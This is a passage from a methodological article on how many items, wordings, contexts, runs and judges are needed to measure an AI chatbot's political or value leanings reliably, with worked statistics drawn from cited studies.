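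With independent answers it would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, a quantity that Didenko and colleagues take from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the total number of answers by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Their released test has 225 items, because one of the 224 scenarios appears twice. With 30 runs, that makes 6,750 answers per model. The typical model's intraclass correlation was 0.985, so the design effect is $1 + 29 \times 0.985 \approx 29.6$ and the effective sample size is about 228. (The researchers report a median of 227 over all the models.) As the number of runs grows, the effective sample size approaches $225/0.985$, which is also about 228, so more runs would add almost nothing. Treating the 6,750 answers as independent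 would give a margin of error of ±1.2 percentage points at $p = 0.5$, but the correct margin is about ±6.5.

Repeating a question adds more information at a normal sampling temperature than at temperature zero. Suppose a model's probability of giving the left-wing answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. The variance between items is then 1/12, the variance of a single answer is 1/4, and the intraclass correlation is one third. Five runs per item carry as much information as 2.1 independent answers, 30 runs carry as much as 2.8, and the limit is 3 however many runs are added. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the variance between items rises to 1/4 and repeats add no information.

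Didenko and colleagues cite this threefold increase in variance from Miller's 2024 work on error bars for model evaluations, in which Miller warns against temperature zero for this reason. Temperature zero can also change what the test estimates. A model that would choose one answer 60 per cent of the time on every item chooses it 100 per cent of the time at temperature zero.

A few repeats are still useful for finding out how consistent a model is, but adding more soon does little to make the score more reliable. In an analysis by Žatuchin, going from 1 run to 20 raised a measure of reliability from 0.347 to 0.365.

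### 148,302 texts on 107 issues

The Swedish study, led from Chalmers University of Technology, multiplied its prompts in the same way on a larger scale. Bruinsma and colleagues combined their 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a press release or a social media caption. They wrote each prompt in three versions, one neutral, one that called the proposal a good idea, and one that called it a bad idea. Each of the six models answered every prompt once at temperature zero, producing 24,717 texts per model and 148,302 in all.

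Only the neutral prompts, of which there are 8,239 per model, measure a model's default stance. In the other two versions, the prompt specifies which side to argue. The models complied in 83 to 93 per cent of the texts when asked to argue in favour and in 97 to 99 per cent when asked to argue against.

The 8,239 texts consist of 77 texts on each of 107 issues. Bruinsma and colleagues don't report how strongly texts on the same issue agree, so the effective sample size depends on an assumed correlation. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for IssueBench, the source of the 77 tasks, which Paul Röttger and others published in 2026. IssueBench has 3,916 task templates derived from real user requests.

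| Assumed correlation within an issue | Effective size, 77 tasks (8,239 texts) | Effective size, 3,916 tasks (419,012 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 958 | 1,068 |
| 0.2 | 509 | 534 |
| 0.5 | 211 | 214 |
| 0.8 | 133 | 134 |

For an average over issues, 51 times as many texts would increase the effective sample size by at most 11 per cent. The additional tasks are useful instead for measuring a model's stance on one issue across many kinds of writing. If half of a model's texts support a proposal, the margin of error on that share is 11 percentage points with 77 tasks and 1.6 with 3,916. A large collection of real requests can also represent ordinary use better than a hand-picked set, and Bruinsma and colleagues note that their 77 tasks are not a random sample.

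Having many texts helps little when they cover few issues, as the comparison with political parties shows. The researchers scored each model's position on an issue from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour) and averaged its distance from each party's position over the 97 issues for which they had one. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, at 1.45 to 1.52 points. But after correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model, including the difference between Grok's distance of 1.92 from the Left Party and 1.49 from the Social Democrats. Neighbouring parties often differ by less than 0.1, and telling them apart would take many more issues than voting-advice questionnaires contain.

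Even 97 may overstate the number of independent issues, because they fall into eight policy domains of about 12 each. If a model's positions within a domain had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 2.1, and the 97 issues would be equivalent to about 46 independent ones. This reduction applies only if the eight domains are a sample of possible topics. A researcher who wants the average over exactly these eight benefits from covering them all.

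More texts would not remove an error that all the prompts share, such as a tendency to support whatever the prompt proposes. One neutral prompt is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the euro", which already suggests a side. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any neutrally framed issue. The five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (average +0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although the two proposals are politically opposed.

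### Thirty questions

Press comparisons often use far fewer items. In a June 2026 Washington Post test, six models answered "more than two dozen" political questions in at most 30 words each (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones, or both.

The exact number appears to be 30. A replication posted on LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, compares its labels with 180 of the Post's for the six models. The percentages in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* also correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 30. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which suits small samples, and treat the questions as a random draw:

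| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 of 30 | 70% | 52–83% |
| Arya (Gab) | 15 of 30 | 50% | 33–67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 of 30 | 43% | 27–61% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 of 30 | 40% | 25–58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 30 | 7% | 2–21% |

The test can distinguish GPT-5.5 from Gemini but not from DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek answered the same questions, so only the ones on which their results differ can show which is further left. If the two models were equally likely to give a one-sided answer, each such question would be like a coin toss. GPT-5.5 is ahead of DeepSeek by three questions, and three tosses land the same way a quarter of the time. If the models also differed on other questions, with those differences cancelling out, the evidence would be even weaker. Six questions would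 all go the same way by chance only 3 per cent of the time, so two models must differ by at least 20 percentage points before a test of this length can distinguish them by the usual standard. The gap of 11 questions between GPT-5.5 and Claude meets that standard whichever questions it came from.

The Post also asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable. That is a sensible check on randomness, but the sample is still 30 questions.

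These intervals cover only the error from the choice of questions, and the replication found that changing the instructions had a much larger effect. With the Post's own prompt, GPT-5.5 again gave mostly one-sided answers. The left-only share fell to 62 per cent without the 30-word limit, and to 34 per cent without any of the Post's instructions. The sampling margin for 80 per cent is about 14 points, much smaller than the 46-point drop to 34 per cent.

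The choice of question population also affected the result. Schaul's list included a question on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The replication dropped such questions and kept only those on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. On this shorter list, GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to 15.8 per cent. The published counts imply that this figure rests on 19 questions asked five times, which gives an interval of roughly 6 to 38 per cent. The shorter list is better for measuring how a model handles current disputes between the parties, but it can't show how the model treats positions outside those disputes.

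The Post took its questions from a larger study with the same limitation. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans of answers from 24 models. With that many ratings, the study measures very precisely how Americans see the answers, but the answers cover only 30 topics. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. If the 30 were a random sample of American political questions, the share of all such questions on which people would see this lean could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 per cent.

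### Two models on the same items

The coin-toss argument extends to longer tests. Suppose two models choose differently on a share $D$ of the items, and their overall shares of left-wing answers differ by $\Delta$. For each item, the difference between their scores is 1, 0 or −1. Its average is $\Delta$ and its variance is $D-\Delta^2$, so the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{D-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

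Items that both models answer alike contribute nothing to $D$, so using the same items for both models is usually much more efficient than drawing a separate set for each.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a power of 80 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which gives

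$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2\,(D-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

To detect a difference of three points:

| Items on which the models choose differently | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 430 |
| 12% | about 1,040 |
| 30% | about 2,610 |
| 50% | about 4,350 |

The last row gives the number of items needed to compare two models near 50 per cent if their answers were unrelated, or if each model answered its own set of items. Didenko and colleagues cite Miller's estimate of about 1,000 items for a three-point difference, which is close to the second row. By the same formula, the 225 items they used are enough to reliably detect a difference of a little over six points between two models that disagree on 12 per cent of the items. Detecting a one-point difference at that level of disagreement would take over 9,000 items.

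Whether related questions count as independent can affect how models rank. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a test that measures how even-handedly a model treats matched requests from opposite political sides. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that the test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. If the score is treated as a share of pairs, the margin of error for Claude's result is 1.3 points if all the pairs are independent and 3.8 points if pairs on the same topic always give the same result. The true margin is presumably in between, so eWeek has some reason to call the top scores a statistical tie. Llama 4, at 66 per cent, is clearly below them under either assumption.

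### Fewer, better items

All these calculations treat items as interchangeable, but some reveal more about a model than others do. Item response theory, which test designers developed for examinations and questionnaires, describes each item separately. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model at position $\theta$ gives the right-wing answer to item $i$ is

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}{1+e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}.$$

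The location $\beta_i$, or "difficulty" in an examination, is the position at which both answers are equally likely. A proposal to abolish income tax would have a higher $\beta$ than a proposal to lower it slightly, because only respondents further to the right would support it. The discrimination $\alpha_i$ determines how sharply the probability changes around that point. Together they fix how much information the item provides about a model at $\theta$:

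$$I_i(\theta) = \alpha_i^2\,P_i(\theta)\,[1-P_i(\theta)], \qquad SE(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i I_i(\theta)}}.$$

Suppose $\theta$ is measured in standard deviations of the models' positions, and an item has a discrimination of 2. If the item's location matches a model's position, the item provides one unit of information. If its location is two standard deviations away, the model's answer is almost certain in advance, and it would take about 14 such items to provide one unit.

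Adaptive testing uses this to choose the questions. The software starts with a question near the middle, estimates the model's position from the answer, picks the question that is most informative at that position, and repeats this until the standard error is small enough. A standard error of 0.3 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.9. With a discrimination of 2, a test would need about 11 perfectly targeted questions to reach it, or about 33 spread evenly from −3 to 3. A real adaptive test would fall in between, because its first few estimates of the model's position would be poor.

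Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, applied item response theory to political leanings, though without adaptive selection. They wrote 105 prompts on economic and social issues and had eight experts and peers review them. To calibrate the items, they trained versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B to be liberal or conservative, and also tested both models without this training. Another model sorted the free-text answers into four levels of agreement or a refusal to take a position. The researchers then fitted one model to the refusals and a second, for graded scales, to the remaining answers. They conclude that the untrained models often avoided the questions instead of taking a side. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator of the formula above, where the standard version has a plus.)

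The calibration has the same weakness as counting repeated runs. Wachter and colleagues follow a rule that each item needs at least five times as many responses as there are items, and they meet it by collecting 105 answers to each item from each of six models. That gives 630 responses per item but only six respondents, four of which the researchers had deliberately trained to be liberal or conservative. The fitted discriminations therefore show which items separate the liberal models from the conservative ones. An item could do that well and still be little help in measuring the smaller differences between commercial chatbots.

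The evidence that such methods can save questions is better for tests of ability. Didenko and colleagues describe PromptEval, which used item response theory to estimate how models' scores on a knowledge test vary over 100 prompt templates, with only as many model queries as two ordinary evaluations need. Knowledge questions have correct answers, and a model that can answer hard ones can usually answer easy ones. Political stances may not follow such an order, because no single position $\theta$ accounts for a model that is liberal on healthcare and conservative on policing.

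Selecting the most informative items also changes what the raw score means. Suppose all models support free museum entry. An adaptive test would skip this item because it doesn't help to rank them, but it belongs in the average if the population of items includes cultural policy. To estimate that average, a researcher must use the fitted curves to predict the answers to the skipped items, then average over the whole population, and the predictions are only as accurate as the curves. A short, well-calibrated test is a reasonable substitute for a long one when ranking models that differ along one dimension. To estimate a share of choices over a broad range of issues, a random sample of items is safer because it doesn't depend on the answers following any particular pattern.

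### From the average to a single question

A longer test reduces the standard error of a model's average stance, but not the spread of its stances around that average. A precise average can therefore be a poor guide to any one answer. If a model picks the left-wing option on 60 per cent of a population of items, someone who predicts "left" every time will be wrong on the other 40 per cent.

The same point applies to differences between models, as the Spearman–Brown calculation shows. The average correlation between items, $\bar r$, is also the share of the variation between models on a single item that their orientations explain. When it is low, a test needs more items to be reliable, and its result is less useful for predicting a model's stance on a particular question. At 0.05, a test with 171 items would rank the models with a reliability of 0.9, but even perfect knowledge of their orientations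 would account for only 5 per cent of the variation in their answers to the next question.

In the Swedish study, for example, Grok was on average as close to the Social Democrats as to the right-wing Moderates. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, on the side of the Moderates and their allies, while the other models averaged about zero. Grok also opposed a third legal gender, scoring −0.46, while the other models supported it. But only 37 of the 74 texts behind Grok's score opposed the proposal, while 25 were balanced and 12 supported it.

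## Spreading the questions over wordings and settings

The standard errors calculated so far cover only the choice of questions. If every question is asked with the same instructions and within the same task, these affect every answer, and averaging over more questions doesn't remove their effect. To reduce it, a researcher has to vary the instructions and the task too. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972 for tests of people, can be used to work out how much to vary each.

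### A separate error for each source

Generalizability theory treats a score as one draw from all the measurements the researcher would have accepted in its place. Anything that could have been different, such as the items, wording, context or run, is a facet. A facet's variance component is the amount of variation in scores that comes from that facet. A G-study (generalizability study) estimates these components, and a D-study (decision study) uses them to predict how precise other designs would be.

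Suppose a researcher samples $n_I$ items, $n_W$ wordings of the instructions and $n_C$ deployment contexts. The standard error of one model's average is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n_I}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{n_W}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{n_C}}.$$

The formula divides each component by the number of levels sampled on its own facet. More items therefore reduce the first term and leave the other two as they were. (If the effects of two facets depend on each other, the interaction gets a term of its own, divided by the number of combinations sampled.)

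This example uses invented numbers. The item variance is 0.25, which is the variance of a yes-or-no answer from a model that splits evenly. The wording effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the context effect has one of 0.10, so a typical change of context moves the share of left-wing answers by about ten percentage points. The context figure is realistic, since the averages for GYROval's four decision roles have a standard deviation of 0.097, though some of that comes from differences between the scenarios.

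| Items | Wordings | Contexts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.112 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 0.052 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.112 |

Adding 9,000 items to the original 1,000 lowers the standard error by 0.001. Spreading the original 1,000 over five wordings and five contexts more than halves it without requiring more answers. The researcher can do this by randomly assigning 40 items to each of the 25 combinations. With only one item per combination, 25 answers are as precise as 10,000 answers under a single wording in a single context.

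In the third design, contexts account for 73 per cent of the error variance, so adding contexts would reduce the error more than adding items. Doubling the contexts would lower the standard error to 0.042, while doubling the items would lower it only to 0.051.

### Which errors average out

A paraphrase of one item affects only that item. Across a thousand items, these effects largely cancel, so they belong with the item variance. An instruction such as "state your opinion" comes before every item, so its effect doesn't cancel. A researcher who paraphrases every item but keeps the same instructions is varying wording effects that more items would average out anyway.

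Two checks by Plisiecki and colleagues illustrate the first kind of error. Three of their items appeared twice in the same questionnaire, and models gave the same answer both times in only 70.5 per cent of cases. Yet when 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires, the models' average answers in each correlated at 0.915. The averages were reproducible even though single answers were noisy, but a response bias would be just as reproducible.

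The formula assumes that the wordings are interchangeable samples from one population. For this to hold, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the variants must share the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. The paper treats temperature, the choice of model and the scoring method as fixed conditions. Averaging within one design doesn't reduce the effects of these conditions, so a researcher should repeat the study under other conditions or report how much the result changes when the conditions do.

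The tested contexts can be a sample or the whole population. A company whose assistant does exactly five jobs can test all five and weight them by use. The context term then disappears, and the standard error in the third design falls from 0.052 to 0.027. Anyone who wants to generalize to untested tasks has to keep the term, and five contexts are too few to estimate it well. If context effects follow a normal distribution, their true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the one estimated from five contexts.

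### Errors in a level and errors in a ranking

Generalizability theory uses absolute error variance for claims about levels and relative error variance for claims about rank order. Absolute error variance includes every source of error, while relative error variance includes only the effects that differ from model to model, because an effect that shifts all models equally doesn't change their order.

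*Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), teaching material from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives an example with people. Real differences between them have a variance of 0.25. Effects that differ from person to person add an error variance of 0.09, and effects common to everyone add another 0.03. The reliability of the ranking, called the generalizability coefficient, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74, and that of the absolute scores, called the index of dependability, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.03), or 0.68.

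A ranking of models is still unreliable if the models react differently to the prompt. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found this with a method that checks a model's internal activations for signs that the model recognizes a test. The ranking changed with the prompt. The study concludes that averaging over prompts could fix the comparison, but adding more test items could not.

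### Repeats, wordings and option orders on a fixed budget

Hung used his variance components to compare designs he had not run. He wanted each model's profile over 15 outcomes to generalize to other prompt formats. His coefficient is the share of the variation in a measured profile that a fresh set of formats and repeats would reproduce:

| Prompt formats | Repeats of each | Scores per outcome | Coefficient |
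|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.81 |

Doubling the number of formats takes as many scores as doubling the repeats, but it raises the coefficient far more. Twenty formats used once each give as high a coefficient as ten formats used five times each, with two fifths as many scores. By the same formula, unlimited repeats of the original five formats would raise the coefficient only to 0.42.

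Hung calculates that a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 formats, assuming that new formats would differ from one another as much as the existing five do. Two of the five were nearly duplicates. A forced choice and a question asking the model to predict that choice gave average profiles that correlated at 0.99. Two others raised a stated cost until the model stopped collecting points, one describing the cost in numbers and the other in words. These correlated at 0.86 with each other, but at 0.01 and −0.29 with the forced choice. Hung acknowledges that a sign error in one of them could explain the negative figure. If it doesn't, the formats may not measure the same preference, and averaging 38 of them would give a precise estimate of a mixture of different things.

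Repeating the runs also helped little in Żatuchin's analysis, which Didenko and colleagues report. As noted earlier, the coefficient rose only from 0.347 with 1 run to 0.365 with 20. These figures imply that run-to-run noise made up only about 8 per cent of the error with a single run, and that no number of repeats would raise the coefficient above 0.366. The other 92 per cent of the error came from facets that repeats don't average out.

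There is no fixed number of repeats that suits every study. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, examined how many brands chatbots name when someone asks for a recommendation. Five runs gave a coefficient of 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. The noise mattered little in the first case because the questions themselves drew very different numbers of brands. He recommends a pilot study, followed by this rule for a coefficient of 0.80:

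$$n_{\text{runs}} = 4 \times \frac{\text{variance between runs}}{\text{variance between the things compared}}.$$

An earlier version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers. He withdrew them after finding that the reliability figures behind them came from synthetic data.

Even when answers are noisy, repeating a question adds limited information. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated results on the same programming task, depending on the model. At 0.59, endless repetition gives as much information as 1.7 independent answers per task, and at 0.95, as much as 1.05. Spending the money on more items is nearly always better. For an ordinary average, run-to-run noise depends only on the total number of answers, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also shows. Asking 1,000 items once therefore reduces this noise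 as much as asking 100 items ten times, and it also reduces the item error. Repeats become necessary when the pool of items runs out.

The same number of samples can also be split between different option orders. Didenko and colleagues describe a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which language models judged answers. GPT-4 agreed with human judgements 60.9 per cent of the time with six samples in one order, and 62.5 per cent with three samples in each of two orders. For ChatGPT, agreement rose from 55.6 to 58.7 per cent. These gains are small, but using both orders also makes it possible to measure the size of any order effect.

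Covering many wordings doesn't have to take many more responses either, because not every item needs every wording. PromptEval, described earlier, asks each question under only some of its 100 templates and uses a statistical model to estimate the rest. According to Didenko and colleagues, its developers found that scores on a single subject of a knowledge test typically differed by about 10 per cent between the best and worst template, while rankings averaged over subjects hardly changed. Randomly assigning items to wordings, as in the invented example, needs nearly as few responses and doesn't require the answers to follow a regular pattern. It gives the average over wordings but not a reliable answer for every item under every wording.

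### When another model scores the text

If the model under test writes articles or advice, another language model usually classifies the value each text expresses. This judge is then a facet as well. A judge that scores every text slightly too far left shifts all the models' scores. One that classifies a particular model's style as left-wing also changes the ranking, and collecting more texts does not remove that error.

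Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this second error for judgements of quality. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models under three prompt settings each) on a scale from 0 to 5, using questions from well-known test sets. Let $\sigma_m^2$ be the variance between the systems and $\sigma_{mJ}^2$ the variance of the judges' particular leanings towards or against each system. With a single judge, the reliability of the ranking approaches

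$$R_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{mJ}^2}$$

as the number of questions grows, and it can't go higher. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, this ceiling was 0.60. With 30 questions, it would take 25 such judges to reach 0.80.

The ceiling depends on which judges the researcher counts as acceptable. Anand deliberately included a weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rises to 0.798 on MT-Bench and exceeds 0.80 on the other three question sets. The scoring instructions also matter. Using MT-Bench's own template, which has a ten-point scale and reference answers, cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3 on the same material.

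The largest improvement came from asking which of two answers was better, in both orders, instead of asking for a score. The ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986, although that result is based on only 11 systems. The judges also picked a system's answer 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. Value researchers could use this method by asking a judge which of two texts is further left. Anand's figures don't show how well that would work for politics, and comparisons would only rank the texts, without showing whether each one is left or right of centre.

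A panel of judges averages out only the errors on which its members differ. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and their ratings agreed with one another more than with those of expert observers. The researchers then compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. The models shared most of the error, and the choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 per cent of it. Requiring a unanimous verdict increased the error. If language models share a view of which opinions are moderate, a panel of them could agree on a political label because of that view, even if the label is wrong.

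Agreement among the items in a single judge's results doesn't help either. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers, each containing a known subset of ten points. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked them and produced usable verdicts on 180. The internal consistency of its verdicts, measured with the yes-or-no version of Cronbach's alpha, was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for the correct verdicts. The statistic was almost unrelated to the judge's accuracy. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7 per cent, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in the number of points they contained.

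With only one judge and one scoring prompt, a researcher cannot estimate how much the judge affects the scores. That requires several judges, several scoring prompts, or a set of correct labels. Correct labels also show the direction of the errors. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4 per cent of points that were absent and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present. The right label for a political text is less certain, so the nearest equivalent is a sample labelled by people with different politics, with the judge's errors counted separately for left-wing and right-wing texts.

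### Whether there is one orientation behind the average

An average is reliable if another sample of questions and settings would reproduce it, but that doesn't establish what it measures. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, also makes this distinction. The average may estimate a set of values that the model has and that affect its answers in every setting, or it may only summarize the different stances the model takes in different settings.

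Zhang and colleagues defend the first view. They define a model's values as a latent, stable structure of preferences, distinct from the answers that express it. In their account, each answer results jointly from the model's dispositions after training, the prompt and other circumstances, and the reasoning the model does before it replies. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, spread over 625 scenarios, and described each model by the whole distribution of its answers instead of a single average. The answers varied a good deal from query to query, which the researchers call "swing", but the centre of the distribution stayed in place.

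They then compared the models with the national populations in the World Values Survey, using a distance measure that covers both the centre and the spread of a distribution. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Differences in the centre accounted for about 92 per cent of the squared distance. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the population of any country.

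These findings are consistent with a stable core, but a model without one could produce them too. Any mixture of stances has a stable centre if the mixture stays the same, and 150,000 answers will locate that centre precisely. A model that was consistently left-wing in half of the 625 scenarios and consistently right-wing in the other half would therefore have a stable centre. The narrow spread is also less surprising given that it compares many answers from one model with answers from many people. One person answering repeatedly would also vary less than a country. Unless the scoring cancels it, a response bias could place a model's centre outside the human range.

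Some of the evidence that models hold on to their positions comes from a task that doesn't involve values. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict the emoji in tweets, and found that the models often repeated the same wrong answer. This is a kind of rigidity, but it is very different from holding a stable view on equality or tradition.

The second view appeared earlier, in Aldahoul and colleagues' statement that a model has no ideology apart from context. Trhlik and colleagues' experiments with writing tasks point the same way. The two views are closer than they sound, since Zhang and colleagues also give circumstances a large part in every answer, and nobody claims that models have nothing in common with themselves from one task to the next. Much of the disagreement is about quantities that a G-study can estimate. Let $\sigma_m^2$ now be the variance between models' averages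 over all contexts, and $\sigma_{mC}^2$ the variance of each model's departures from its average in particular contexts. The expected correlation between the models' scores in two contexts is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{mC}^2}.$$

A correlation near 1 means that models differ in much the same way in every context, and one near 0 means that a model's place in one context doesn't predict its place in another. GYROval's correlations between roles, 0.65 and 0.35, fall in between, and both are lowered by the limited number of scenarios. On the secular axis, role-specific departures and scenario noise together are nearly twice as large as the lasting differences between models. Didenko and colleagues have not yet separated the departures from the noise, and list a full G-study as future work.

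A harder test of the first view would be to estimate a model's orientation from some contexts and use it to predict the model's answers in contexts of a different kind. If the predictions are clearly better than those based on the average of all models, the estimate is useful beyond the contexts it came from. This wouldn't locate a structure inside the model, but it would be enough for most people who ask about a chatbot's politics, because they want to know what it will say next.

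### The weights decide the average

Whichever view is right, the average depends on how much each context counts. If $\mu_c$ is a model's average in context $c$ and $w_c$ is the weight of that context, with weights that add up to 1, then

$$\theta = \sum_c w_c\,\mu_c.$$

In an invented example, model A scores 80 when giving advice and 40 when writing articles, on a scale where 100 is furthest left. Model B scores 62 in both. If the two settings have equal weight, A averages 60 and is to the right of B. If advice makes up 70 per cent of use, A averages 68 and is to the left of B. The order changes at 55 per cent. Asking more questions would not settle which model is further left, because that depends on how much of the use is advice.

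Weighting every role equally is still a choice. GYROval has four equally weighted roles, so a quarter of its score comes from judging someone else's conduct, the role with the most emancipative and secular answers. A developer of software agents would do better to look at the agent role alone. Weights based on real use would suit a claim about what the public encounters, but companies hold most of the usage data, and usage differs between products and over time.

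The weights should at least be the same for every model in a comparison. Didenko and colleagues took their question format from an earlier benchmark, CDEval, and point out that it fits the weights of its prompt templates separately for each model. Two models' scores are then averages over different mixtures of prompts, and part of the difference between the scores may come from the weights.

Reporting results separately is sometimes better than averaging them. Chetvergov and colleagues published separate value profiles for ratings, choices and written answers because the three did not agree well enough to meet the researchers' conditions for combining them.

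### A moderate average with no moderate answers

Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer 90 per cent of the time in half of the contexts and 10 per cent of the time in the other half. Its average is 50 per cent, the same as that of a model that splits evenly in every context. With enough data, a researcher could report the first model's average with a margin of one point and call the model moderate, even though it is never close to the middle in any context. The standard deviation across contexts distinguishes the two models, because it is 40 points for the first and zero for the second.

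This happened with two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, in an earlier study by Didenko's group. They chose individualist options in some scenarios and collectivist options in others. The distribution of their answers had two peaks, and the mean fell between them. GYROval's score is also an average, so it has the same weakness, as Didenko and colleagues acknowledge.

At temperature zero, a histogram of items will have two peaks even if the model leans only slightly one way or the other on each item. It is more informative to average the answers for each topic or context over several wordings, at a normal sampling temperature. If those averages fall into two groups, the average of each group and what its contexts have in common describe the model better than the overall mean does.

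### What to state with a score

A reader can interpret an average value score if the report of it gives:

- the population of items, how the researcher drew the sample, and how many items are reverse-keyed
- the number of wordings of the instructions, the paraphrases, option orders and languages, and how the items were divided among them
- the contexts and decision roles, with their weights and the reason for those weights
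- any user cues in the prompt, history or memory, with separate scores for each kind of user and for no cue
- the model version, the temperature and the number of runs, with confirmation that the repeats were new answers (in Anand's study, the software connecting to the models at first returned stored copies for 99.8 per cent of them)
- the judge and its instructions, if a model scored the texts, and its error rates in each direction against human labels
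- the mean, a standard error that covers every facet sampled, and the spread across items and contexts, with the average for each context
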